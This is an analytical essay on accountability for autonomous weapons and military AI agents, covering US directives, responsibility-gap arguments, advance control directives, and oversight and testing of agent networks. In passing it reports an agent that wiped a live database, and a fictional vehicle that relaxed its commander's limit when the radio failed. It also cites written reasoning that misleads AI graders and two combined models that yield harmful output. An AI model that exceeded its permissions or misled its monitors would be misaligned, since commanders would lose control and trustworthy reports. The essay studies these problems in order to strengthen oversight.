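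The law could also leave the doctrine unchanged and treat the machine as a weapon. The law of armed conflict requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. If Lind lets the vessel fire, knowing that it cannot distinguish a fishing boat from a minelayer, Lind is directly liable for the attack, and the vessel need not count as a subordinate. This fits the U.S. force-structure model, which classes the vessel as equipment. It does not cover accidents that nobody foresaw. But a human gunner who fires on the fishing boat by an honest and reasonable mistake usually commits no war crime either, so the law would treat the machine's victims no worse than the gunner's.

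### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets policy for the people who use such weapons. It took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced the November 2012 version. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including armed platforms with people aboard.

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. The uncrewed vessel's gun is therefore semi-autonomous, because Lind's permission has to name the target. If Lind instead allowed the vessel to fire on any boat it found laying mines, the vessel would select the target, and the same gun would count as autonomous. An ontology that stored "autonomous" as a fixed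 property of the gun would not capture how its classification depends on the order.

The directive requires developers to design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) states that they must also follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. These rules already bound commanders, so the directive's main addition is the duty of care. It does not specify who is responsible if everyone took care and the weapon still hit the wrong target.

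Allied policies also rely on words such as "appropriate". The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes a British standard of "appropriate human oversight" and a NATO principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply". The NATO wording comes closest to something a modeller could enforce, because a check could reject any mission record that lacks a named person, but people would have to judge whether the oversight was appropriate.

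The American directive may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. The 90 days ended in early September, apparently without a new version. In July, Just Security argued for tighter definitions because writers routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that there is no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

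The armed forces' targeting doctrine has moved further. Officials approved a revision in April 2026 but did not publish it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The revision describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and future systems as ones in which AI initiates them while people monitor. It adds that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible if the doctrine describes the future and the official the present, but then the official's assurance does not show what commanders will be held responsible for later.

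### The responsibility gap

In "Killer Robots" (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument that no one could fairly be held responsible for what autonomous weapons do. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. In his view, a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for deaths like these, and he considers three candidates for that responsibility.

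Sparrow considers whether the programmer, the commander or the machine itself could be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. The programmer may have warned everyone about the system's limits, and cannot predict what a machine that learns and makes its own choices will do. The more the machine decides for itself, the less the orders of the commander who sent the aircraft determine what it does, and Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame people for what they could not control. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

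"Responsible" here means that someone can fairly be blamed. Under the U.S. Army's rule, a commander always has to answer, but Sparrow argues that this commander might have to answer for something that was not their fault.

In the 2019 paper "Responsibility for Killer Robots", the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disputes the step about control. He argues that commanders can control whether the harm happens at all, for instance by keeping the weapon in port, even though they do not control each targeting decision. Generals have the same kind of control over human troops. They do not aim the rifles, but few people think this frees them from blame for what an attack does.

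This answer works well for a vessel like the one in the example, whose behaviour Lind can limit closely, but it is less convincing for Sparrow's aircraft. Lind's decision to sail may determine whether a fishing crew dies, but if nobody could have expected the vessel to fire, most people would call the death an accident and not blame Lind. To be responsible for an outcome, a commander therefore needs some ability to foresee it as well as control over it.

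*Meaningful Human Command*, a 2026 paper on military robots by Adam Hepworth, Zena Assaad and colleagues, argues that there is no responsibility gap, because people make a series of decisions before any weapon reaches the field and so a chain of responsibility always exists. That is true of causal responsibility, and an ontology that recorded each decision and who made it could reproduce the chain. But the existence of a chain does not mean that anyone in it did wrong. Ten people might each make a reasonable decision and together send out a vessel that sinks a fishing boat.

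### A directive in place of supervision

The advance control directive addresses the part of the problem that concerns foresight. S. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposed it in a 2023 chapter, *Meaningful Human Command*. The proposal starts from the premise that people supervise badly at the speeds at which some machines work. A system that shoots down incoming missiles acts too fast for anyone to follow, and nobody stays alert for weeks while an underwater vehicle crosses the ocean at a few knots. A swarm has too many machines to watch at once. An operator nominally in charge of any of these may be blamed for events they had no real influence over.

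Devitt models a solution on the advance care directive. Since the 1970s, patients have used these documents to refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation in case they later lose the ability to decide. Others then act on the patient's earlier decision, and the consequences may include death. A directive's validity depends on how it was made. It carries more legal weight if the patient understood the options and had sustained conversations with doctors, and misleading information can undermine it.

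In the military version, the commander prepares with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and people with operational experience. They run the mission in simulation, slowing down parts that are too fast to follow and speeding up the dull ones. At each point, the commander considers what the machine should do and at what risk. The commander then signs a document that records the results and covers a particular system, set of missions and period without communication. When contact returns, the machine provides a record of what it did. Devitt lists rules for robots that search for trapped miners as an uncontroversial case. Devitt does not endorse autonomous weapons in general, but argues that any justified use of one should have a directive that sets out the justification.

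An advance control directive is meant to establish the commander's moral responsibility by meeting three conditions. The commander must have decided freely, known the relevant circumstances, and been able to act on the decision. A commander who signed under pressure from superiors fails the first condition, and one who saw only the favourable tests fails the second. For legal responsibility, Devitt draws on the lawyer Rain Liivoja and colleagues, who hold that a distant device is still under command if an identifiable person directs its activities and is accountable for its behaviour. The directive would document that connection between the person and the device.

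Devitt acknowledges considerable evidence that medical care directives do not lead to the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and real situations differ from the ones people discussed. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind, and that commanders can restrict the directive to functions whose behaviour is acceptable. This is only partly reassuring, since Devitt also leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough.

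Another difference is that patients accept risks to themselves, whereas commanders mostly accept them on behalf of other people, such as a fishing crew that has not consented. The patient's right to decide about their own body, which is much of the reason for respecting a care directive, therefore has no counterpart here. Doctors and relatives can also see when a patient would not have wanted a care directive to apply in some unexpected situation, whereas an uncrewed vessel applies the text as its programmers encoded it.

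The International Committee of the Red Cross, which Devitt cites, would object for another reason. It wants humans to supervise autonomous weapons effectively and to be able to intervene and deactivate them in time, and it wants a ban on those that target people. If nobody can reach the weapon, even a directive the commander prepared carefully fails the requirement for timely intervention.

### Lind's directive for the search

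Devitt suggests nine kinds of content for a directive and leaves the details to each country. The table is a draft directive for the uncrewed vessel in the example mission. It includes Lind's decision on whether the vessel may follow the launch out of the search area.

| Content | Lind's clause | An ontology could hold | People have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | In daylight tests the vessel named 98 of 100 small boats correctly | The test result and its conditions | Whether boats in this bay resemble those in the test |
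| Context | Operate only in daylight, with visibility above one mile | Both limits | Whether the bay is too crowded today |
| Mission | Search the western half until nightfall; if the launch leaves while the radio is down, follow it for up to two miles, then return to the boundary and wait | Task, area, trigger and distance | Whether two more miles are worth the risk |
| Law and governance | Use no force without Lind's permission, which names the target and expires after 30 minutes; radio failure means no permission | The permission and its limits, with a check that treats absence as refusal | Whether an attack would be lawful |
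| Goals and risk | Lose the launch rather than endanger other traffic | The order of priority | What counts as endangering a boat |
| Responsibility | The maker answers to the navy for identification within the test conditions; the skipper answers to Lind for any redirection; Lind answers to the fleet commander for the mission | Who answers, to whom and for what | How to divide blame when causes combine |
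| Safety | If navigation fails, stop searching and call the crewed boat | Trigger and response | Whether stopping is safe in that place |
| Retrieval | The crewed boat recovers the vessel if it breaks down | The task and who has it | Whether to break off the search for it |
| Records | Log every contact, including those the software discards | The types of entry | Which contacts deserve a closer look afterwards |

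An ontology could represent part of every clause, although OWL would need additions such as those in KAoS to express the permissions. Most of the judgment is about whether the clause suits the situation. The planning team can judge this in advance for the two-mile limit, which depends on charts and on how much Lind wants to find the launch, but it cannot do so for the number of boats in the bay that afternoon.

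The capability clause shows why a stored fact needs interpreting. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence from cardboard wheels that the enemy set up as a decoy. The confidence figure measures how well the image matches what the software learned, not the probability that a truck is there. Similarly, the crew of a minelaying launch has good reason to disguise it as a fishing boat.

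The draft also has no instruction for the vessel to help people it finds in the water. Devitt raises a similar case, in which an autonomous vessel could help a stranded vessel nearby only by giving away its position, and argues that commanders must take responsibility for inaction too. The master of a crewed ship has a legal duty to assist people in distress. The uncrewed vessel has no master aboard, so the planning team would have to foresee this case and Lind would have to add a clause, perhaps to break off the search, stay with the survivors and call the crewed boat.

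### What the signature settles

If the vessel has Lind's permission to fire on the launch and shoots at a fishing boat by mistake, how much Lind is to blame depends on what the directive contained.

If the accident happened in daylight, the error was foreseeable. A vessel that misidentifies two boats in 100 will misidentify about one if it meets 50 in an afternoon. Lind signed a document that gives this error rate, and could have asked for a photograph or sent the skipper to look before giving permission. The directive makes it easier to prove what Lind knew, but it may not be enough for a criminal conviction. The Yugoslav tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient for attacks on civilians, but the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge.

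If the vessel fired after dark, it did what Lind's directive had forbidden, so the inquiry would examine the maker or whoever loaded the clause into the vessel. Lind could be blamed only for ignoring a sign that the vessel did not stay within its limits.

The third possibility is that engineers knew the software often failed on boats with raised nets and left this out of the briefing. Lind is then like a patient who signed after being given misleading information, and the blame falls largely on the people who withheld the result. To establish this, an investigator would need a record of what Lind saw before signing, so it would help if the ontology linked the signature to the version of each test report that Lind had read.

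A commander with forty systems and a deadline may sign forty advance control directives without reading them. Their signature would then identify who to blame without improving their foresight. Devitt warns against this kind of box-ticking and wants commanders to be trained and assessed in probabilistic reasoning and hypothetical scenarios. A senior commander would need only a summary of each directive but would accept ultimate responsibility for its use. How many systems one commander can understand well enough is an empirical question, and the chapter does not test its proposed method.

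### Mission command for machines

Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to give machines much more freedom than a directive would. They start from mission command, in which commanders leave the method to subordinates. They object that meaningful human control, the standard many campaigners and governments have favoured, assumes an operator who can watch and intervene. This requires a communications link, which an enemy can jam. Devitt has the commander work through decisions beforehand, whereas Hepworth and colleagues rely on shaping the machine's preferences and constraints, and on testing, training and the ordinary discipline of a military unit.

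To examine whether mission command works for machines, they rated six of its principles and compared their ratings with those Robert Bunker gave in a 2020 paper for the Association of the United States Army.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues | Reason for the newer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | A commander can have confidence in a machine, but it cannot trust the commander |
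| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as functional confidence | The machine can hold a working model of the mission |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | Intent supplies goals and limits for its planning |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Orders can state a result without a method |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within functional bounds | It can solve local problems that nobody programmed specifically |
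| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | It can estimate risks and compare options |

The evidence for the newer ratings is a fictional story. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy missiles prevent an evacuation by air. The commander sends him to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers three routes. The commander picks the middle one, partly under trees, and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

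Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle is in a communications dead zone, so its message does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when the news arrives, and the soldier reaches surgery.

The story explains the idea clearly but cannot test it, because Hepworth and colleagues invented both the vehicle and its mission. They describe the capability as fictional, and they could just as easily have written a vehicle that misread the intent.

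The detour is also a strange basis for rating the vehicle's initiative as "yes" within bounds, because the vehicle exceeded a limit that the commander had set. A human driver would probably have done the same, and the detour exceeds the limit by less than a minute on a 40-minute journey. But the vehicle relaxed its own limit because the radio had failed, which is the opposite of the rule in Lind's directive. If the uncrewed vessel at sea also gained freedom to act when it lost contact, its software could classify firing on the launch as serving Lind's intent. A designer has to specify which limits the machine may exceed to achieve the commander's purpose and which are absolute, and the commander's spoken order doesn't make that distinction.

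Approval after the event also complicates the record. If the soldier had died on the detour, the commander could truthfully say that nobody had authorised it, while the maker could say that the vehicle acted as expected under mission command. A log should record the times of the decision and the approval separately, and show which of the two the vehicle relied on.

The order's 5 per cent limit applies only to changes of route, so it does not count time lost by slowing down. Together, rerouting and slowing down may cause a delay of 9 or 10 per cent. A person would understand that the commander cared about the total delay, but software needs the limit to refer to arrival time.

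Hepworth and colleagues accept that real missions would need a machine-readable version of the intent, the constraints and the available actions, and they suggest Onto4MAT, an ontology for teams of people and machines that Hepworth helped to develop. Mission command would settle who decides what and with what accountability, and the ontology would represent those decisions, roles and constraints for the machine. They do not show how the ontology would encode the evacuation order, though the 5 per cent limit suggests that this would have been a useful test.

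They would also let a machine break its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines, and give robots an equivalent of rank to show what each is fit to do and how information should flow. The U.S. force-structure model could not represent this, because it does not allow equipment to hold a billet. If such a rank carried authority over soldiers, it would meet resistance. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study in which American military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed the machines than in teams where the machines gave direction.

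## AI agents on the staff: responsibility when tasks are delegated at run time

Hepworth and colleagues wanted machines to divide up a mission and hand parts of it to one another. Software on a commander's staff will probably do this sooner than vehicles will, because a program can start another program in seconds. Such an AI agent consists of a language model or similar system, a set of tools it can call (such as database searches), a memory, and a control loop that lets it work towards a goal step by step. Most of the models described so far assume that a person lists the parties and their tasks before an operation starts, but an agent that starts other agents adds parties and tasks during the operation.

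### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the U.S. Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched the Agent Network project. According to the official announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the project's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options that commanders see within seconds. The Department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. It also promises rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight throughout development and fielding.

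The project builds on work by Palantir and Lumbra. Palantir makes the software behind the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help the U.S. military find targets, and Lumbra makes software that coordinates agents. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the project and describes its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the first uses are decision-making and predictive targeting, and units will later get agents from a common network instead of building their own tools.

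A weapon that fires at a target from the agents' list would presumably still count as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09 because an operator picked the target, even though software selected the candidates.

The promised oversight of AI agents will be hard to deliver. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official from outside the project says many offices are starting to deploy agents and are enthusiastic about letting people build their own. The official considers tracking each agent's performance a major challenge and expects that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

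In November 2026 the office in charge became the Super Intelligence Office. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that its existing programmes continue. The Department appears to have published no test results for Agent Network. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts want the renamed office to share more information with the public, as its predecessor did.

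The Department plans another reorganisation that may affect who answers for autonomous systems, a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command to build and sustain uncrewed systems. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) gives 1 October 2027 as the target for an initial capability. The command is to have powers like those of a military service. Some of these need legislation, but according to the memo the defense secretary can delegate the powers already available. The regional commanders would choose the systems and use them in combat, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This resembles the existing division between administrative and operational control. But if an uncrewed vessel acted on bad advice from a staff agent, an inquiry might have to deal with the command that supplied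 the vessel, the command that used it, and the office that supplied the agent.

### Why fixed roles stop fitting

The U.S. force-structure model records a post, its superior and the skills it requires. It does not need to record which files an intelligence officer opens, because other officers can read the collection plan and ask questions about it. An AI agent, however, draws up a new collection plan for every query. If a commander asks whether the enemy is using a certain harbour, an agent that checks satellite images might report no ships, while one that checks electricity use might report that the cranes run all night. The choice of source shapes the commander's decision, but the commander cannot tell from either answer what the agent left out.

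Tools cause a different problem because, as Richard and colleagues point out, an agent exercises whatever authority its tools allow, whether or not a commander has granted it. Illia Pashkov, the founder of a software company, told Defense One about a firm whose agent wiped a live database. The agent evidently had the access to do this, though presumably nobody had meant to permit it. An ontology therefore needs separate relations for what an agent is able to do and what it is permitted to do, and a program should compare the two before the agent starts work.

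Roles also carry assumptions about competence. An officer who has qualified for a difficult task can usually do the easier ones, but an AI agent may not be able to. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, a War on the Rocks commentary by a writer who runs dozens of agents at home as a hobby, cites published tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a much older model could do. The commentary proposes organising agents under commanders and qualifying them on real missions. Since an agent cannot be answerable, the commander would have to own every authority and risk.

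Army Cyber Command has started to assign roles to AI agents. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) describes a task force that began in April with agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer, and has since mapped out agents for an entire Cyber Protection Team. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, says that his headquarters reviews daily and weekly what agents may do alone and what a person should check. For now, people check everything. An agent's permissions change from week to week while its job title stays the same. Each permission therefore needs its own record of when it starts, when it ends and who granted it.

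### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Richard and colleagues studied whether tests can support the promised oversight. They screened 26 public documents, mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and extracted 240 practices for testing and evaluating military AI. They then identified the assumptions about the system under test behind each practice, and grouped the resulting eight assumptions into four clusters. Finally, they formulated ten narrow claims that testers might still be able to support.

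| Cluster | What established tests assume | What an agent does | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can set out the system's behaviour, inputs and connections in advance (three assumptions) | Composes new actions, picks its sources and gains tools after certification | 3 |
| Stability | Repeated trials are comparable, old results stay valid and the objective is fixed (three assumptions) | Varies from run to run, accumulates memory and changes priorities | 3 |
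| Composability | Parts behave in the assembly as they did alone (one assumption) | Receives inputs that other agents write as they go | 4 |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to stop it (one assumption) | Works faster than the operator can follow | None |

Their reasoning starts from the assurance case, a standard structure for showing that a system is fit for use. It consists of claims about the system, evidence from tests, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. Suppose a laboratory shows that a planning agent gave sound advice in 500 trials, and the agent then gains two data sources and three months of memories. The evidence is still true, but the argument that it applies to the agent in service is weaker. An office could then pass every required test without learning much about the system it is using.

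Richard and colleagues show that this problem is plausible, but not how serious it is. They infer the strain from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods, and did no operational testing. Classified programmes may have solved problems that remain open in public documents. Some outside evidence supports the concern about assemblies. In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, which Richard and colleagues cite, two AI models each complied with harmful requests less than 3 per cent of the time, but an attacker who combined them got harmful outputs 43 per cent of the time. Because the experiment involved a deliberate attacker and no command staff, it shows only that models that are safe individually may not be safe in combination.

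The missing claims about supervisability matter most for accountability, because oversight is half of what the Department promised. Richard and colleagues left these claims out because they require experiments on human operators, which their documents did not cover, and a measured baseline for the system those operators supervise.

### Three command scenarios

Richard and colleagues use five fictional scenarios to show the operational effects. Three of them bear directly on who is responsible for what.

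In one example, an agent maintains a naval task group's picture of ships and submarines. It looks for gaps in the picture, chooses which radar, aircraft, acoustic sensor or allied report to query, and updates the display. The agent therefore decides both where the gaps are and whether it has filled them. If it never identifies a patch of sea as a gap, it directs no sensor there, and the display may show the same blank water as it would if the patch were empty.

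The watch then changes, and the relieving officer takes over the tactical picture. The agent has stored its own inferences with the observations without marking which is which. A "submarine, probably heading north" from the previous watch may rest on one faint sound and a guess about fuel. No rule requires a new test, because the software has not changed. NATO's JC3IEDM already attaches a source, time and validity to each reported fact. To cover this scenario, a data model would also need to record which facts each inference came from and when a sensor last observed each area.

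In the scenario about responsibility at a boundary, each nation in a coalition has its own agentic system, rules of engagement and chain of authorisation. A shared system above them, the orchestrator, requests information from the national systems and combines the prose summaries they return. When a new ally connects its system, an engineer would see an ordinary integration, but the connection changes who exchanges information with whom, and no national authority need have approved the change. Richard and colleagues argue that the old list of connections determined what each nation answered for, as well as describing the technology.

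Suppose the new ally's rules treat any vessel inside a certain zone as hostile, while an older member's rules require a hostile act. The new ally's system reports a hostile vessel, the orchestrator passes on the word "hostile", and the older member's commander orders an attack through the national chain of command. The new ally can say it never ordered an attack, and the older member can say the system it certified did not include this source. If nobody owns the orchestrator, no one has to explain why it left out the difference between the two rules. An ontology that stored "hostile under the new ally's rules" and "hostile under the older member's rules" as separate classifications would help, but only if the systems exchanged structured data instead of prose.

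In the third scenario, an agent tracks the state of all units in a theatre and continuously proposes new tasks for them, which an officer approves or rejects. One proposal might move a maintenance unit between support areas. Another might, an hour before the main attack, move the unit that screens it and leave the attackers exposed. A conventional test would class both as "reassign a unit" and try only one of them. An ontology could distinguish them if it recorded which unit protects which operation and when, and a KAoS policy could then require a senior commander's approval for proposals like the second.

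The number of proposals each officer sees depends on the agent's rate of output, not the size of the staff. An officer who receives 20 an hour on a quiet day can spend three minutes on each. If fighting raises the number to 120, the officer has thirty seconds for each, when mistakes do the most harm. Approval rates rise both when the system becomes more reliable and when officers stop checking, so a high rate could mean either. If 2 per cent of proposals are bad, even an officer who catches every bad one has about a 13 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of approving 100 in a row. An unbroken run of approvals is therefore weak evidence that an officer has stopped checking, unless the run is quite long.

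Richard and colleagues conclude that when officers approve almost everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision. They want commanders to measure how often operators reject proposals and to document the reasons. Testers could also insert known errors into an exercise and count how many the officers catch, a technique engineers already use on machines. The officer is still recorded as the person who decided each reassignment. To judge how much blame the officer deserves, an inquiry would also need to know how many proposals were waiting at the time of each approval and how long the officer had the proposal open.

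The scale of current operations shows why this matters. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes officials who say that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, in the conflict with Iran. That is about one target every four minutes on average. Many people shared the work, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a decision, and faster staff work need not mean careless approval. To settle whether targets were approved carefully, the Pentagon would have to publish review times and rejection rates.

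### Limits, expiry dates and owners

Richard and colleagues think testers can still support claims that are narrow enough. A developer could define a mission envelope, meaning a particular role under stated conditions, and claim only that a planning agent works within it, rather than certify the agent as safe. Makers of self-driving cars do this when they restrict a car to certain roads, speeds and weather. Testers can then choose cases that fall within the stated conditions. Military conditions are harder to state in advance, because an enemy has a reason to create conditions that nobody listed. Richard and colleagues suggest adapting methods from regulated civilian industries that generate test scenarios from an ontology, which would give command ontologies a use in testing as well as in operations.

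Testers would also have to examine the steps an agent took, since it can act unsafely and still reach a good final answer. Some researchers have an AI model grade the record of steps, but the agent's written reasoning can mislead the grader. In one study, changing that reasoning while leaving the actions unchanged raised the rate at which graders wrongly passed or flagged runs by up to 90 per cent. Checking an agent's actions is therefore safer than checking the reasons it gives.

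Executable constraints are checks of this kind, in which a program like a KAoS guard blocks any tool call that breaks a rule. The rule "Never send an order to a vessel" suits this method because the checker only has to recognise one type of call. The rule "Do not endanger other traffic" is as hard to check here as it was in the Mission Execution Ontology. Some researchers would instead accept a contract that the agent fulfils with at least a stated probability. That may be tolerable for a weather summary, but a commander would probably want a hard block on any call that fires a weapon.

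Test results would also expire, perhaps on a set date or after an event such as a new tool, a new agent in the team or a measured change in behaviour. To detect a change in behaviour, testers could keep a frozen copy of the certified system, give it a sample of the live inputs and compare its answers with those of the system in service. A growing difference would suggest that the old results no longer apply. But agents vary from run to run, so testers must first measure the normal variation, and nobody yet knows how much change should prompt a new test.

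Testing cannot remove all uncertainty. Richard and colleagues propose assigning what remains to an owner, and they let the authority that fields the system judge whether the risk is acceptable. An owner can do little without the power to restrict or withdraw the system. In the coalition scenario, for instance, if the officer who owned the uncertainty about the orchestrator could not disconnect the new ally, an inquiry could identify that officer afterwards, but the officer could have done little beforehand. Many of the methods are still preprints, and none has been validated in military command.

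### A planning agent joins the search

Suppose the staff officer in the example mission has a planning agent. The agent may read contact reports, charts and shipping notices, and may recommend where to draw the line between the two halves of the search area. It may not send orders to either craft.

1. At 14:00 the staff officer asks the agent where the line should run until nightfall.
2. The planning agent starts a second agent, the traffic agent, and asks it which fishing boats will be in the western half. It does not pass on Lind's wish to avoid harming other traffic, so the second agent has no reason to be especially careful.
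3. The traffic agent finds a list of departures in shared memory. The list is from the day before. The contact log contains the skipper's report of two fishing boats in the west at noon, but the traffic agent does not open the log.
4. The traffic agent answers that it expects no fishing boats. The planning agent turns this into "the western half is clear" and recommends moving the line a mile east, which gives the uncrewed vessel more water to search.
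5. The staff officer approves the new line in Lind's name, and the summary appears on Lind's screen.
6. At 16:10 the uncrewed vessel reports the launch in the west. Lind, who believes that no fishing boats are there, names the contact as the target and permits force. The vessel fires two minutes later and hits a fishing boat.

Everyone stayed within their permissions. A guard that checked the shot would have found a valid permission, a named target and an unexpired time limit. The cause lies partly in the relations between the agents, which did not exist before 14:00, so no model written before the mission could have listed them. A program would have to add them to the model as they arose.

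| Time | Relation to record | What an inquiry could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The staff officer gave the planning agent the task, with its permissions and their end time | Which person the work began with |
| 14:02 | The planning agent gave the traffic agent part of that task, in these words | That Lind's concern for other traffic got lost |
| 14:02 | The traffic agent received read access only, until 14:30 | Whether it exceeded its authority |
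| 14:03 | The traffic agent used yesterday's list; the contact log was available but unread | How the mistake arose |
| 14:04 | "The western half is clear" derives from that list and is an inference | That nobody had observed it |
| 14:10 | The staff officer approved the line after seeing the summary but not the list | What the approval covered |
| 16:11 | Lind permitted force after seeing the summary | Why Lind had no doubts |

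A rule can keep authority from growing as agents pass it on. Whenever agent a delegates to agent b, the software requires that P(b) ⊆ P(a), where P(x) is the set of actions x may perform, and that b's permission end no later than a's. The traffic agent could then never order a vessel to move, however many delegations separated it from the staff officer. The software must also compare P(b) with the tools b has, as the wiped database shows. Protocols for handing over tasks between agents, which Richard and colleagues consider promising, could record who granted what to whom.

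A program can find the person responsible for the traffic agent's task by following the delegations upward until it reaches a human, here the staff officer, and then following the ordinary chain of command to Lind. This works only if the duty belongs to the task and not to the agent, because on a common network such as the one the Department plans, the same traffic agent might serve three headquarters at once. The force-structure model allows a unit only one parent for each kind of command relationship, so it could not represent the agent as a subordinate of all three, but three separate tasks can each have their own parent. The traffic agent's developer would still not appear in any of these chains, and the model would need another relation to identify it.

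Some vocabulary for these records already exists. Richard and colleagues cite extensions of PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing where data came from, that capture agents' instructions and tool calls almost as they happen. PROV has relations for deriving one item from another and for acting on somebody's behalf, but it has no terms for what anyone was allowed to do, so a developer would have to combine it with policies like those in KAoS. Ready-made combinations are probably rare, since only one of the 63 defence ontologies surveyed by Dilworth and colleagues counted as agentic.

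Because OWL makes an open-world assumption, the developers must declare the records of the traffic agent's tool calls complete before a reasoner can conclude that the agent never opened the contact log.

Such records would be useful during the mission as well as after it. Suppose the staff officer notices at 15:00 that the list is a day old and deletes it. The sentence "the western half is clear" remains in the planning agent's memory and on Lind's screen. If the software has stored the derivations, it can find everything that came from the list and withdraw it or mark it as doubtful. The correction matters only if it reaches Lind before 16:11, which is why Richard and colleagues include speed in their claim about corrections.

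After the accident, the log would show that the traffic agent read the old list, but not that the list caused the mistake. To test this, investigators could replay the run several times from its recorded inputs, with and without the list. If the agent reported a clear western half in 17 of 20 replays with the list and in 2 of 20 without it, the list would be the likely cause. This method can test only what the software recorded, and it could not show whether the staff officer would have drawn the line differently.

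It is still unclear who is responsible for the statement about traffic. Lind relied on it, but the staff officer had approved a line on the chart, and nobody had approved the statement. The staff officer also had a duty to keep track of all reports, including the skipper's, and so might have caught the error. A stricter model could require a person to accept each inference before it appears on the commander's screen as fact. That would make someone responsible for every such statement, but it would also give the staff officer a steady stream of items to approve, which is how approval became routine in the force-allocation scenario.
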